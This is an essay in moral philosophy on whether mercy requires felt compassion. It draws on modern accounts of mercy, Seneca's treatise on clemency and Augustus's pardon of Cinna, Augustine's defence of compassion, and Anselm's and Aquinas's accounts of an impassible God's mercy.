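# Does Mercy Require Felt Compassion?

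## Mercy, compassion and the question of whether one needs the other

Mercy, broadly understood, is treating someone in one's power less harshly than one could, for that person's good. A creditor can show it to a debtor and a soldier to a beaten enemy; when a ruler or a court shows it in punishing, the usual word is clemency. Philosophers have written little about it. In his thesis *Mercy*, Andrew Brien (1991) counted little more than two dozen articles from the previous quarter of a century and knew of only two extended treatments, one of which Seneca addressed to the emperor Nero in about AD 55. Those who have written about mercy disagree greatly over whether it has to come from a feeling, and ordinary usage does not settle the matter. The main definition in the Oxford English Dictionary, as Ransome (2008) quotes it in *Above the Sceptred Sway*, begins "forbearance and compassion shown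 by one person to another who is in his power". A further sense, the forbearance of a conqueror who may grant or refuse it as he likes, does not include compassion.

The disagreement can be illustrated by varying a judge's state of mind while keeping the sentence the same. A judge must sentence a woman for theft, and the law allows five to ten years in prison. The judge gives her five. *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (Markosian 2013) presents a case like this as an example of mercy that should be uncontroversial, but the judge in that case acts out of compassion. In one version of our case, the thief's story brings the judge to tears, and she cannot bear to impose more than the minimum. In a second, she feels nothing in particular, but concludes that the thief's deprived childhood and evident remorse are good reasons to spare her the extra years. In a third, she applies a rule she wrote for herself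 long ago, under which every remorseful first offender gets the minimum. Such a rule is a policy of leniency, a set of criteria fixed in advance that determines who gets the milder treatment.

The thief has received leniency each time, since leniency is just the milder of two available treatments, whatever the reason for choosing it. It is harder to say whether she has received mercy each time.

### What most writers agree on

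In *Mercy*, the Oxford legal scholar Adam Perry finds agreement on three conditions for mercy. The giver must have a choice between harsher and milder treatment, where the milder treatment prevents or relieves more harm to the recipient. The giver must choose the milder treatment. And the choice must be in some sense unconstrained, so that the giver could have been harsh instead.

What counts as milder depends on the person and the circumstances. Perry imagines a former mafia member who has turned informer. He is safe in prison, but his old associates will kill him the day he gets out. Pardoning him would harm him more than refusing to, so the pardon would not be merciful.

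Writers agree less on the third condition than they appear to, because they mean different things by "could". Some mean that the harsher treatment would have been just, others that the law permitted it. Perry objects that a pirate can show mercy by letting his captive live, although neither justice nor the law gave him any right to kill. He takes the freedom in question to be freedom from outside checks. Surprisingly, this implies that a sentencing judge never shows mercy, even to the thief, because the judge answers to courts of appeal. Markosian thinks that the relevant sense of "could" depends on the conversation. Lawyers discussing the judge will ask whether the law permitted ten years, while a committee of moral saints will ask whether morality did. The two groups may disagree about whether the same sentence was merciful without either misusing the word.

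Markosian offers this partly to explain why people's intuitions about mercy differ so much. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher George Rainbolt, a Nazi doctor whose job is to torture children feels compassion for one of them and spares her. Rainbolt thinks this is clearly mercy, and Markosian thinks it is clearly not, since torturing her was never permissible. Both accept that the doctor feels compassion, so even someone who thinks compassion is necessary for mercy need not think it is sufficient.

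Anyone who agrees with Perry about judges can imagine a governor instead, deciding whether to commute a ten-year sentence to five. The governor can weep, deliberate or consult a rule just as the judge can.

### The puzzle about justice

An older problem is how anyone can be both just and merciful. Anselm raised it about God in the Middle Ages, and it applies equally to a judge.

Suppose the thief deserves ten years. In the argument Ransome sets out, it is just to impose the punishment a wrongdoer deserves and unjust to impose less. Mercy means imposing less when nothing obliges one to, so a merciful judge is an unjust one. Jeffrie Murphy, a legal philosopher who wrote on mercy in the 1980s, put it more harshly, writing that on this reasoning mercy is a vice, "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality". In *The Morality of Mercy*, Hurd (2007) describes herself as a retributivist, someone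 who thinks punishment should match desert, and says a retributivist cannot defend suspending a just punishment without contradiction.

Now suppose the thief deserves five years, because facts about her case make the offence less grave than the wording of the statute suggests. The contradiction disappears, but giving her five years no longer seems merciful. Alwynne Smart argued in 1968 that a judge who ignored such facts would be unjust, so a judge who takes them into account is only doing her job. Aristotle called this *epieikeia*, or equity, the correction of a general rule where it fits a particular case badly.

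Several philosophers have tried to reconcile mercy with justice. H. Scott Hestevold proposed that a crime may deserve any one of several penalties, so if five years and ten are both just, a judge who chooses five is being generous. Critics reply that a judge's job is to determine the one deserved penalty. Murphy argued that creditors can show mercy but judges in criminal court cannot. A creditor has a right to repayment but no duty to insist on it, so he can waive the debt without injustice to anyone.

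In *Mercy*, Tasioulas (2003) defends a place for mercy in criminal sentencing. He accuses those who reduce mercy to justice of stretching the idea of justice to cover every morally relevant consideration. In his view, charitable concern for an offender's plight is a separate source of reasons, which can justify punishing her less than she deserves. Traditional examples include a seriously deprived upbringing and sincere repentance. He acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that calling an act unjust seems already to imply that one should not do it. The boundary between mercy and justice is also a problem, since a retributivist may well argue that a deprived upbringing lessens guilt and is therefore a matter of justice.

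The puzzle concerns how much punishment the thief gets, and the dispute over feeling concerns why she gets it, but a position on one affects the other. Someone who thinks mercy requires compassion has to explain why a judge's tears should shorten this thief's sentence while the next thief, with the same record but a less moving manner, serves ten years. Basing mercy on reasons allows the two thieves to be treated alike, but then one has to answer Smart's question of why following such good reasons is anything more than justice.

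### The parts of compassion

Some of the disagreement arises because the word "compassion" covers several things that usually occur together. Strauss and colleagues reviewed the psychological literature in *What is compassion and how can we measure it?* (2016), found no agreed definition, and proposed one with five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person who suffers, tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that result, and being motivated to help. *Mind full of kindness* (2022) classes the first two as cognitive, the next two as affective, and the last as motivational.

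In thinking about mercy, it is useful to distinguish noticing that someone suffers, feeling moved by it, caring about the person, and wanting to help. Even ordinary people can have one of these without the others. As the Global Compassion Coalition points out in *What is Compassion* (2026), a person can read another's distress accurately, as an effective bully must, and have no wish to reduce it. Some psychologists define compassion as having two components, sensitivity to suffering and the motivation and skill to relieve it. According to *Dimension-Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion*, recent physiological work suggests that the two may rely on partly distinct regulatory systems, though this is not established.

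In humans, feeling compassion does seem to contribute to the wish to help. *Toward Generalized Concern* (2021) draws on research which found that children are more likely to help someone after being prompted to feel strong concern. This is evidence that the wish can come from compassion, but it doesn't rule out other sources.

Suppose an agent can weigh reasons and act on them but has no experience of emotion. It could notice that ten years in prison would make the thief miserable and understand that almost anyone in her place would feel the same. Nothing obvious stops it from wanting to help, if wanting means having her relief as an aim and acting on it. It could not feel moved, and it would have no discomfort to tolerate. Whether it could care about her is harder to say. It might, if caring means steadily giving weight to her welfare for its own sake, even when that hinders the agent's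 other aims, but not if caring requires being hurt by her pain.

Felt compassion here means being moved by another's suffering, an experience that brings concern for the sufferer and a wish to help. An unfeeling agent lacks this experience by definition, but it may still have much of what the experience brings.

Writers on mercy do not always say what they mean by compassion. Markosian means a feeling; one of the judges in his examples defends her sentence by citing the "deep compassion" she felt for the prisoner. Tasioulas uses "compassion" interchangeably with "charity" and "humanity" for a class of reasons that arise from the value of relieving a wrongdoer's plight. So two people could agree that mercy requires compassion, one meaning a feeling and the other a kind of reason for acting, and still disagree about whether a judge who feels nothing can show mercy.

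### The act, the agent and the person spared

People who ask whether mercy requires felt compassion may be asking about the act, the agent, or the recipient, and the answer may differ for each.

Whether the five-year sentence was an act of mercy is a separate question from whether the judge is a merciful person, someone with a settled disposition to show mercy. Perry notes that a merciful person sometimes fails to act mercifully and that a person who is not merciful occasionally does. Both he and Markosian take the act to be the more basic notion, and Markosian thinks it natural to say that a merciful person is just a person inclined to perform merciful acts. If so, being a merciful person requires no feeling beyond what merciful acts themselves require.

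Tasioulas asks for more, reserving the virtue for someone who has cultivated a sensitivity to the value of mercy "in thought, feeling and action". Brien describes the merciful character as a sensitivity to another person's great need that produces an attitude of concern and care, which leaves open how much of that attitude has to be felt. One can consistently hold that the calm judge did a merciful thing but is not a merciful judge.

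The thief serves five years whatever the judge felt, so if she loses something when the judge feels nothing, her loss is not a longer sentence. Carla Johnson (1988), in her thesis *Mercy*, argued that mercy's moral worth lies in the values it expresses, those of attachment, the personal and the particular. A judge who checks a file against a rule expresses little of these. Tasioulas fears that leniency can turn into contempt, which is worse than coldness, when it serves some other goal and lacks charitable concern for the wrongdoer. He cites Nietzsche's powerful man, who leaves offenders alone because he sees them as parasites and is strong enough to tolerate them. That man lacks concern, but whether concern has to be felt is the same unsettled question as whether caring does.

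In Markosian's thought experiment "Mercy Court", a judge takes a truth serum that makes it impossible to say anything false, then must persuade the person she spared that she showed mercy. Markosian thinks it clear that she can win only if she acted out of compassion. Selfish motives, concern for a third party, or the mere belief that anything harsher was impermissible would not be enough. The tearful judge should win easily. But the calm judge can say that she looked hard at the thief's life and wanted her to have those years back, which is not among the motives Markosian rules out. The thief might accept that as mercy and still wish that the judge had felt something. That wish would be a reason to think the thief had missed out on something, but not a reason for her to change her mind about whether the act was merciful.

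About the act itself, writers divide into three camps.

On the compassion account, sparing someone is mercy only if compassion or a similar feeling for that person motivates it. The tearful judge shows mercy, and the other two show at most leniency.

On the principled-judgment account, mercy is a correct response to reasons for leniency, whatever the judge feels. The calm judge is the clearest example. The rule-follower also shows mercy if her rule identifies the right reasons, as does the tearful judge if her feelings have led her to those reasons.

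On the intention account, which Perry credits to Brien, mercy requires only the intention to spare the other person harm, whatever the motive behind it. All three judges can meet that standard. The rule-follower fails to meet it only if she was thinking of her rule and not of the thief at all.

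## Augustus pardons Cinna: Seneca's case for clemency without pity

Seneca wrote *On Clemency* for the emperor Nero, who was about eighteen and had the power of life and death over his subjects. Seneca was a Stoic, and the Stoics held that a wise person is free of grief, fear and every other passion. Their critics concluded that Stoicism could give a ruler only harsh advice, and Seneca answers that charge in much of the treatise. Two books survive, and the second breaks off mid-argument. Older English translations include John Basore's *On Mercy*, in *Seneca's Essays Volume I*, and Aubrey Stewart's *Of Clemency*, in *Minor Dialogues, Together With the Dialogue on Clemency*. In these versions, "mercy" and "clemency" both translate the Latin *clementia*, and "pity" translates *misericordia*.

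### The plot and the interview

Seneca takes his chief example from Nero's own family. Augustus, Nero's great-great-grandfather, had come to power through civil war, and by Nero's age he had joined in the proscriptions, in which Rome's rulers published lists of citizens to be killed. When Augustus was past forty and staying in Gaul, an accomplice of Lucius Cinna, a grandson of Pompey, informed him that Cinna was planning to kill him while he offered a sacrifice. The accomplice knew the time, place and method.

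Augustus called a council of his friends and then spent a sleepless night, groaning and talking to himself. He asked whether he should let his would-be murderer walk about at ease while he lived in fear. Then he fell silent, and when he spoke again he was angrier with himself than with Cinna, asking why he should go on living if so many people wanted him dead. Seneca remarks that Augustus, who had once sat at dinner while Mark Antony dictated a proscription edict, could not now bear to kill one person.

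His wife Livia interrupted him. She said that physicians try the opposite when the usual remedies fail. Augustus had been severe with conspirators, but she named five who had followed one another in quick succession. She advised him to try clemency now. Cinna was under arrest and could do no more harm, and pardoning him could help the emperor's reputation.

Augustus thanked Livia, cancelled the council and sent for Cinna alone. He had a second chair brought in and asked Cinna not to interrupt. He reminded Cinna that he had spared his life after finding him in the enemy's camp, let him keep his father's estate, and given him a priesthood ahead of men whose fathers had fought on the winning side. Then he accused Cinna of plotting to kill him. When Cinna protested that he would never do anything so mad, Augustus reminded him of his promise not to interrupt and recited the place, the accomplices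 and the name of the man who was to hold the dagger. Cinna looked at the floor. Augustus asked whether he really hoped to rule, when he could not protect his own household and had just lost a lawsuit to a freedman's influence.

The lecture lasted more than two hours, and Seneca says it was the only punishment Augustus meant to inflict. At the end Augustus granted Cinna his life a second time and proposed that they become friends. Later he gave him the consulship without being asked. Cinna stayed loyal and made Augustus his sole heir, and according to Seneca nobody plotted against the emperor again.

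The pardon may not have happened as Seneca describes it. Adler (2011), in *Cassius Dio's Livia and the Conspiracy of Cinna Magnus*, compares the only two surviving accounts, Seneca's and a later one by the historian Cassius Dio. They disagree about the date, the place and even the conspirator's first name. Seneca's details point to Gaul between 16 and 13 BC, whereas Dio puts the plot in AD 4 and implies that Augustus learned of it in Rome. Dio also reports a revolt against Augustus in AD 6, which conflicts with Seneca's claim that Augustus faced no more plots. Suetonius, Velleius and Tacitus never mention the conspiracy, and some scholars think it a fiction. Others reply that Seneca would hardly have told Nero a baseless story about Nero's own family. These doubts make little difference to what Seneca thought clemency was, but they weaken his evidence that it works.

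### Livia's reasons

Livia's reasons all concern Augustus, and she says nothing about Cinna's youth or what death would mean to him. In Dio's version she speaks at length about the practical value of clemency to a monarch, and Adler argues that Dio portrays her as self-serving and manipulative. Seneca has no such reservations and draws the same lesson himself just before he tells the story. He says that a king who kills his enemies multiplies them, as pruning multiplies branches, because relatives and friends take each victim's place.

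Livia's advice to pardon Cinna is policy in the ordinary sense, because she recommends the pardon for its results. It is not yet a policy of leniency with criteria, since she is considering only one prisoner and has no view about whom to spare next time.

If Livia's reasons were the only ones Augustus had, he was lenient to Cinna but not for Cinna's good, and most writers would hesitate to call that mercy. On the intention account, the pardon can still count as mercy, because Augustus meant to spare Cinna's life and whatever he hoped to gain by it was a further motive. But he also had misgivings before Livia spoke. Seneca describes him lying awake, troubled that Cinna was young, well born and otherwise blameless, and says he was happy to find someone who supported him. He may have wanted to spare Cinna already and lacked only a respectable reason. The consulship he gave Cinna doesn't settle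 the matter, because it could have been a kindness or another way to secure his loyalty.

### What Seneca means by clemency and by pity

Book 2 opens with a story about Nero. His prefect Burrus needed written authority to execute two brigands, and when he produced the paper after many delays, Nero exclaimed, "Would that I had not learned to write." Seneca praises this extravagantly and says he tells the story because he wants Nero's natural impulse to become a principle. Presumably a ruler who spares people because he can't bear to sign will stop sparing them once he gets used to signing.

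Seneca then gives several definitions of clemency, because any single one might leave something out. He defines it as restraining the mind from vengeance when one has the power to take it, as a superior's leniency towards an inferior in fixing punishment, and as an inclination of the mind towards such leniency. He thinks a further definition, moderation that takes something off a deserved punishment, comes close to the truth, but it invites the objection that no virtue gives anyone less than his due. He then appeals to what he says everybody understands, that clemency means stopping short of what one might deservedly have imposed.

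These definitions are not equivalent. A ruler who let a prisoner off out of boredom would be lenient in fixing the punishment, but he would have no inclination towards leniency and no vengeful impulse to restrain. Pity is not part of any of the definitions. Seneca adds that the opposite of clemency is cruelty, which he defines as harshness of mind in punishing. Strictness is a virtue, so it cannot be the opposite of another virtue, and a judge can therefore be both strict and clement.

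Seneca calls pity, unlike clemency, a mental defect. He warns that people can fall into cruelty when they mean to be strict and into pity when they mean to be clement, though he grants that the second mistake is less dangerous. He associates pity with old women who weep over the worst criminals and would break open the prison if they could.

The insult rests on the Stoic theory of the passions. According to *Trois traits négatifs de la misericordia dans le second livre* (2006), a study of Seneca's treatment of pity, the Stoics divided the passions into four kinds: desire for a future good, pleasure in a present one, fear of a future evil and distress at a present one. Pity is distress at an evil that has happened to someone else. A Stoic could not accept even moderate pity, because a passion, once it has taken hold, leaves no rational part of the mind to control it.

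Scholars have long noticed that Book 1 is friendlier to compassion than Book 2. In it, Seneca has Nero boast that one culprit's youth and another's old age moved him to compassion. Some see a contradiction between the books, while others point out that Seneca is writing there in Nero's voice, not his own.

### Testing the argument

Seneca's case against pity in Book 2 runs roughly as follows.

1. Pity is distress at another person's misery.
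2. A wise person is never distressed.
3. Distress clouds judgment, so it makes people worse at seeing the facts, finding remedies and weighing what is just.
4. People who pity look at the sufferer's plight and ignore what brought it about.
5. A wise person does everything for sufferers that pitying people do, and does it calmly.
6. So a wise person can show clemency without pity, and does it better.

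Whether Seneca rejects compassion depends largely on how it is defined. He calls pity the failing of a weak nature that "succumbs to the sight of others' ills". In the terms of Strauss and colleagues, this is less like feeling for a sufferer than like failing to tolerate the discomfort that results, so his criticism doesn't apply to much of what compassion includes. Peter Levine, who has translated the central passage, even thinks we would now use the word "compassion" for what Seneca recommends, a clear-headed goodwill that does not copy the other person's sorrow.

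The claim that a wise person is never distressed depends on the Stoic doctrine that virtue is the only good, which few people outside the school accept. On this view, health, freedom and life are advantages but not goods, so a prisoner who loses them has not suffered a true evil. Without this doctrine, sadness at the prisoner's misery looks like an accurate response to something bad. Seneca adds that greatness of mind cannot coexist with sorrow, but that is more an ideal of dignity than an argument.

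Seneca's point about clouded judgment is plausible and needs no Stoic premises. Augustus is a fair example, since he spends his bad night contradicting himself and settling nothing, while Livia, who seems perfectly calm, has a plan. Yet Augustus was awake partly because he couldn't bear to kill a young man. An emperor without that distress might have held the council, heard the usual advice and ordered the execution. Distress can make someone worse at deciding and still be the reason he thinks there is a decision to make. At most, Seneca has shown that a judge should calm down before passing sentence.

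Seneca complains that pity "regards the plight, not the cause of it", but a few lines later he defines it as sadness at ills that a person believes to be undeserved, and that belief involves a view about the cause, even if a mistaken one. Cicero had written that nobody pities a parricide or a traitor at his punishment. According to *Trois traits négatifs de la misericordia dans le second livre*, Seneca portrays pity more negatively than the usual Stoic view does, to sharpen the contrast with clemency, which is supposed to take account of what each person deserves. He is similarly stricter about tears in *On Clemency*, where the wise man's face never changes, than in *On Anger* and his letters, where he allows that even a wise man's eyes may fill before reason has had time to respond. Still, his complaint about pity has some force, because people do sometimes pity the guilty, and pity can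 lead them to favour the thief with the more moving manner.

Whether mercy requires compassion depends mainly on Seneca's claim that the wise person does everything the pitying do. The wise man will give a hand to the shipwrecked, shelter to the exile and alms to the poor. He will restore a son to his weeping mother, free the captive and the gladiator, and bury even a criminal's body. He will relieve other people's tears without adding his own. Seneca says the wise man does all this because he is "born to be of help to all" and serves the common good. Kant later used this figure of the wise man.

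This is believable of someone who already has that conviction. It is less clear what would happen if an ordinary person lost their pity and nothing replaced it. The research on prompting children to feel concern suggests that in many people the feeling helps motivate mercy.

Seneca also thinks that the calm helper treats people better. Most of those who make a show of pity, he says, fling their alms insultingly and shrink from touching the people they help, whereas the wise man gives as one human being to another from a common stock. This argument deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it concerns how recipients are treated as well as what they are given. But the comparison is unfair, since Seneca's targets are people who want to seem pitying, and someone who really feels pity may not shrink from anyone.

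The argument gives good support to the view that a person with firm goodwill can be merciful without being distressed, but much less to the view that pity is always a defect.

### Why the wise man does not pardon

Although his book praises clemency, Seneca says in its last surviving chapter that the wise man will not pardon. A pardon in law lifts the legal consequences of a crime, but Seneca uses the word more narrowly, to mean letting someone off a punishment that one judges he ought to suffer. The wise man never does this, because he never omits anything he ought to do.

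Seneca's wise man achieves much the same result as a pardon without pardoning. He merely reprimands an offender who is young enough to reform. He acquits a man who did wrong because he was misled or drunk. He lets enemies go unharmed, sometimes with praise, if they fought to keep a treaty or defend their freedom. In each case he goes by what is fair and good rather than the letter of the law, and he holds that the person he lets off deserved nothing worse.

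This avoids the conflict between mercy and justice, but it makes clemency look very like Aristotle's equity, and Smart's objection then applies to it. It also fits poorly with the definition that Seneca says everybody understands, in which clemency stops short of a deserved penalty. Hestevold's idea that one offence can deserve any of several penalties might reconcile the two accounts, but Seneca never tries to reconcile them. He may not have felt much need to, since the tension between justice and mercy came from Enlightenment ideas of impartiality and equality, as Tuckness and Parrish (2014) argue in *The Decline of Mercy in Public Life*.

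Seneca suspects that the dispute over pardon is about words, because everyone agrees on what the wise man will do. The wise man will remit many punishments and save many people whose characters can still be reformed, much as a good farmer props up crooked trees.

The Cinna story suggests that Seneca is only half right about pardon. In the Latin, Livia advises Augustus to pardon Cinna (*ignosce*), and when Augustus grants Cinna his life he calls him a plotter and a parricide. He never suggests that Cinna deserved anything less than death. By the standard of Book 2, then, Augustus did what a wise man would not do. One could instead say that Cinna did not deserve to die, because he was young, had a clean record and could still reform. Cinna lives on either description, but he owes Augustus a debt only if his life was a gift rather than the correct sentence. Augustus plainly thought there was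 a debt, because he proposed to find out whether Cinna would be as sincere in owing his life as Augustus had been in granting it.

### Clemency and tired cruelty

Two chapters after the story, Seneca compares Augustus with Nero, to Nero's advantage. He grants that Augustus was mild in old age, but notes that this came after the slaughter at Actium and the proscriptions, and he does not call "weariness of cruelty" clemency. The comparison is partly flattery, and Seneca doesn't mention Cinna here, but it brings his pardon to mind. Augustus sounds tired of killing when he asks whether punishment will ever end, and Livia recommended clemency because severity had stopped working.

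If Seneca means the remark seriously, two rulers could spare the same man in the same way and only one of them would have shown clemency. So although he rejects pity, he still cares about the agent's state of mind. He says that true clemency, in someone with unlimited power, is self-control together with a love of the human race as of oneself. It does not begin in remorse for earlier violence, and low desire, rashness and the bad example of earlier rulers do not corrupt it. A little later he tells Nero that clemency also makes rulers safer. He may be giving a very young emperor a reason to acquire the virtue without thinking that this reason should still motivate Nero once he has it.

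Elsewhere in Book 1, Seneca adds that staying calm about wrongs done to other people does not make a man merciful. He has to keep his temper when he is the one who is hurt. Seneca's wise man has no anger, so for Seneca it must be enough that the wise man has been wronged, has the power to take revenge and does not. He can't consistently limit clemency to people capable of anger. This passage might suggest that limit when read with his definition of clemency as restraining the mind from vengeance, since nobody else would have anything to restrain.

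The requirement of love is harder to interpret. The Stoics thought that a wise person has *eupatheiai*, good states of feeling that differ from passions. A Gifford lecture by the historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji, in the Gifford Archives, explains that they counted certain kinds of love among these states. The sage vigorously pursues his family's welfare but has learnt not to grieve if he loses them. Clemency without pity can therefore still involve feeling, as when Seneca's wise man helps people gladly.

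Seneca's appeal to love of the human race does not support the compassion account, because that love is not compassion for Cinna and would be just as strong if someone else had held the dagger. He describes the wise man's goodwill as consulting people's interests, examining their characters and finding the right treatment for each. Someone who felt no warmth could do all of this. It is uncertain whether Seneca would have called that person clement, because he argues against cruel rulers and tearful ones and had no occasion to consider a ruler who was steadily benevolent and felt nothing.

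### Augustine's objection

More than three centuries later, Augustine objected in *City of God* to the Stoics' condemnation of compassion. He wrote that Christians ask less whether a devout person is sad or angry than why. He defined compassion as a fellow-feeling for another's misery that prompts us to help if we can. He held that it obeys reason, and so is no vice, when people show it without violating what is right, as when they relieve the poor or forgive the penitent. He noted that Cicero, who was skilled with words, praised Julius Caesar's compassion as the most admirable of his virtues.

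Seneca defines pity by the sorrow it causes in the person who feels it, whereas Augustine includes the urge to help in the emotion and leaves open whether reason governs it. On Augustine's definition, Seneca's objections apply to the women who would break open the prison, but not to a judge who looks harder at a case out of compassion and then decides it properly.

Augustine also thinks the Stoics had already conceded the point. He retells a story from the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, who was at sea with an eminent Stoic when a storm blew up and the philosopher turned pale. When Gellius later asked why, the philosopher showed him a book by Epictetus, which taught that impressions strike the mind whether it wants them or not, so even a wise man may tremble or feel sad for a moment. But he can choose whether to assent to the fear, and unlike the fool, he withholds his assent. Augustine concludes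 that on this theory passions affect the wise man but reason stays in charge, which is what everyone else believes too, so the controversy is "one of words rather than of things". He adds that it would have been more honourable for the philosopher to turn pale out of compassion for someone else.

A Stoic can reply that Augustine has overlooked the role of assent. *On Anger* allows the wise man to feel a pang at the sight of a prisoner. The pang becomes pity only when he assents to the judgment that something truly bad has happened and that sorrow is the fitting response. By then his reason cannot govern the emotion from outside, because it has already erred by assenting. So what Augustine calls compassion obedient to reason is either a momentary pang together with a rational wish to help, which the Stoic allows, or a mistaken judgment that the person has already made.

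The reply is consistent, but it needs the doctrine that virtue is the only good. If the prisoner's misery is a real evil, neither judging it to be one nor feeling sad about it is a mistake. So the dispute seems less verbal than Augustine claims. In a later book of *The City of God*, he repeats that it is verbal, but then says that the citizens of God's city grieve and rejoice while they live on earth, whereas Seneca's wise man never grieves. Julia Maia suggests that Augustine, who reconstructed the Stoics from indirect sources and for rhetorical effect, cared less about whether a wise man is subject to passions than about the principle that orders them.

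Augustine accepts, however, that some can relieve suffering without sharing it. Straight after defending compassion, he wonders whether being subject to such emotions is part of the weakness of this life. The holy angels, he says, punish without anger and help the miserable without sharing their misery. People speak of angels as having these emotions because angels' actions resemble those that the emotions prompt in humans, and scripture calls God angry for the same reason. Augustine does not say whether the angels' help is truly mercy or mercy in name only, a question that Aquinas would have to answer about God.

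## A God without passions: how Anselm and Aquinas explained divine mercy

Medieval theologians believed that God, like Augustine's angels, helps the miserable without sharing their misery. In the classical Christian tradition, God is both supremely merciful and impassible. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a philosopher who rejects the doctrine of impassibility, defines it in an interview, White Horse Inn's *Does God Suffer* (2007), as the claim that nothing outside God affects God and, in particular, that God experiences nothing like grief. In another passage of the interview, printed as Modern Reformation's *Does God Suffer*, he explains the traditional reasoning that everything must depend on something that itself depends on nothing, which is God. On this view, a prisoner's tears cannot make God sad, because God's condition would then depend on the prisoner.

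In this tradition, the supreme giver of mercy feels no compassion. Someone who holds the compassion account has to say either that the theologians misdescribed God or that they used the word "mercy" loosely. The case is useful even to people who don't believe in God, because they can still ask whether the idea of a merciful being without compassion makes sense.

### Anselm: the effect without the feeling

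In the *Proslogium*, Anselm, an eleventh-century monk who became archbishop of Canterbury, argues that God is whatever it is better to be than not to be. He thinks it better to be compassionate than not, and better to be passionless than not, so he could not resolve the conflict between these attributes by dropping one.

In the chapter *How he is compassionate and passionless*, Anselm asks how God can be both. To be compassionate, he says, is to have a heart made wretched by sympathy for the wretched, and a passionless being feels no sympathy. But he also asks where the wretched get so much consolation if God is not compassionate. He answers that God is compassionate "in terms of our experience" but not in terms of his own being. We experience the effect of God's compassion, but God does not experience the feeling. The Latin words for effect and feeling, *effectus* and *affectus*, are nearly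 identical.

Anselm therefore accepts that compassion is a feeling and concedes that, strictly, God has none. His answer, that God is merciful because we receive the effect of compassion, is not enough on its own to explain mercy. A clerk who loses a death warrant also gives the condemned man that effect, but we would not call the clerk merciful.

In the next chapter, Anselm argues that God spares the wicked because he is supremely good, and that someone who is good to both the righteous and the wicked is better than someone who is good only to the righteous. He compares God's compassion to a river that we can see flowing although its spring is hidden. He doesn't explain what this goodness consists of in a being that feels nothing.

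He also admits that we cannot comprehend why God saves some people and condemns others who are just as wicked. If a human judge did this, we might suspect that one prisoner had moved the judge more than the other, but that can't explain the choices of a God without passions. Removing a judge's emotions removes one cause of unequal treatment, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will treat like cases alike or be able to explain why not.

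### Aquinas: love without sorrow

Nearly two centuries later Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar, took up the problem in his *Summa Theologica*. In the article *Whether mercy can be attributed to God*, he answers the objection that mercy is a kind of sorrow, as the theologian John of Damascus had said, and that there is no sorrow in God. Aquinas explains that a merciful person is called *misericors* because he has a *miserum cor*, a sorrowful heart. He feels sorrow at another's misery as though it were his own, and so he tries to dispel it. Aquinas says that sorrowing over misery does not belong to God, but dispelling it "most properly" does, because only some kind of goodness can remove a defect and God is the source of all goodness. He concludes that mercy belongs to God in its effect, not as a passion.

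Aquinas is close to Anselm so far, but he also has a theory of what lies behind the effect. In *Whether love exists in God* he explains that a passion is an act of the sensitive appetite, the kind of desire that works through the body, and always involves a bodily change, such as the heating of blood around the heart in anger. He argues in *That the passions of the appetite are not in God* that God has no senses and so no passions. But there is also an intellectual appetite, the will, and some of its acts have the same names as passions. Sorrow still cannot belong to God, because sorrow by definition involves something bad happening to the one who feels it. Love and joy do not involve this, so they can belong to God. To love a person is to wish that person good, and a will can do this without a body.

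Aquinas concludes that God loves literally but sorrows only metaphorically. In his discussion of human mercy, he adds that God shows mercy only out of love, because he loves us as belonging to him, and the careless clerk lacks this kind of love.

Readers have to piece together Aquinas's account of divine mercy from several places. Johnson, in *A Note on Thomas and the Divine Mercy*, finds it puzzling how little Aquinas says about the subject, which never gets a full question in the *Summa*. The pieces also don't fit together perfectly. In an earlier work, Aquinas lists "compassionate" with "angry" and "repentant" among the words that scripture applies to God by metaphor, because God does what those emotions would lead us to do. If God is merciful only in the way he is angry, divine mercy looks like a figure of speech.

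But mercy differs from anger because much of it can remain without the feeling. A judge who punishes from a sense of justice, without anger, is not angry in any sense, whereas someone who relieves another's misery without sorrow, because he wants that person to be well, still has much of what we mean by mercy. Supporters of the compassion account will say that the missing feeling is the essential part.

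Aquinas also answers Anselm's worry about justice. A man who owes a hundred coins and pays two hundred does nothing unjust, and God likewise acts mercifully by doing more than justice requires. Aquinas says the same of someone who pardons an offence against himself, since the pardon is a kind of gift. This explanation fits the person who was wronged, as it fits Murphy's creditor, but it is less clear that a judge, who is punishing an offence against someone else, has anything of her own to give.

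### Human mercy and clemency

Aquinas uses Augustine's definition of compassion to define human mercy. He then asks why another person's misery should sadden us, since sorrow concerns evils that we ourselves suffer. One reason is love, which makes us think of a friend's misfortune as ours. The other is the thought that the same thing could happen to us. Aquinas believes this is why the old, the wise, the weak and the fearful are more merciful, while people who think themselves too powerful to be harmed are less so. People who have already lost everything feel no pity, because they fear nothing worse. God cannot be harmed, so his only reason for mercy is love.

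Aquinas also has to explain how mercy can be a virtue if it can cloud a judge's mind. He distinguishes two senses of "sorrow" at another's misery. One is a movement of the sensitive appetite, which is a passion and not a virtue. The other is the will's displeasure at what is bad for someone else. Reason can govern that displeasure and, through it, the bodily feeling, and mercy of this kind is a virtue. Aquinas thinks the Stoics' case against pity holds only for feelings that reason does not control.

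Aquinas ranks mercy, considered in itself, as the greatest of the virtues, because relieving the needs of others belongs to someone who stands above them. For humans, who have God above them, charity is greater because it unites them with God. Aquinas therefore treats God, who needs nothing and fears nothing, as the standard example of mercy, and humans as secondary examples.

In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), Aquinas treats clemency and mercy as separate virtues. Clemency reduces punishment, while meekness calms the anger that might make the punishment too severe. Clemency and mercy can lead to the same act from different motives. A merciful person relieves someone's suffering because it displeases him as if it were his own, while a clement person spares an offender further punishment because he judges that to be equitable.

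The calm judge who gives the thief five years could therefore be clement without feeling any sorrow. But Aquinas says clemency comes from "a certain sweetness of disposition" that makes a person recoil from causing pain, and he uses this to distinguish it from equity. This partly answers Smart's objection that a judge who responds to good reasons for leniency is only being just. Two judges could reduce a sentence for equally good reasons, and only the one who was reluctant to hurt the prisoner would be clement.

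### Whether humans need the feeling

Aquinas comes closest to asking whether a good act needs emotion in *Whether passion increases or decreases the goodness or malice of an act*. One objection he considers is that an action is better the more it resembles God's. According to this objection, God and the angels relieve the unhappy without fellow-feeling, so it is better for us to relieve them without it too.

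Aquinas replies that God and the angels have no sensitive appetite, so their goodness does not depend on keeping one in order. Humans do have one, and their goodness is more complete when it includes more of their nature. Just as it is better to will something good and do it than only to will it, it is better to be drawn to the good by feeling as well as by will.

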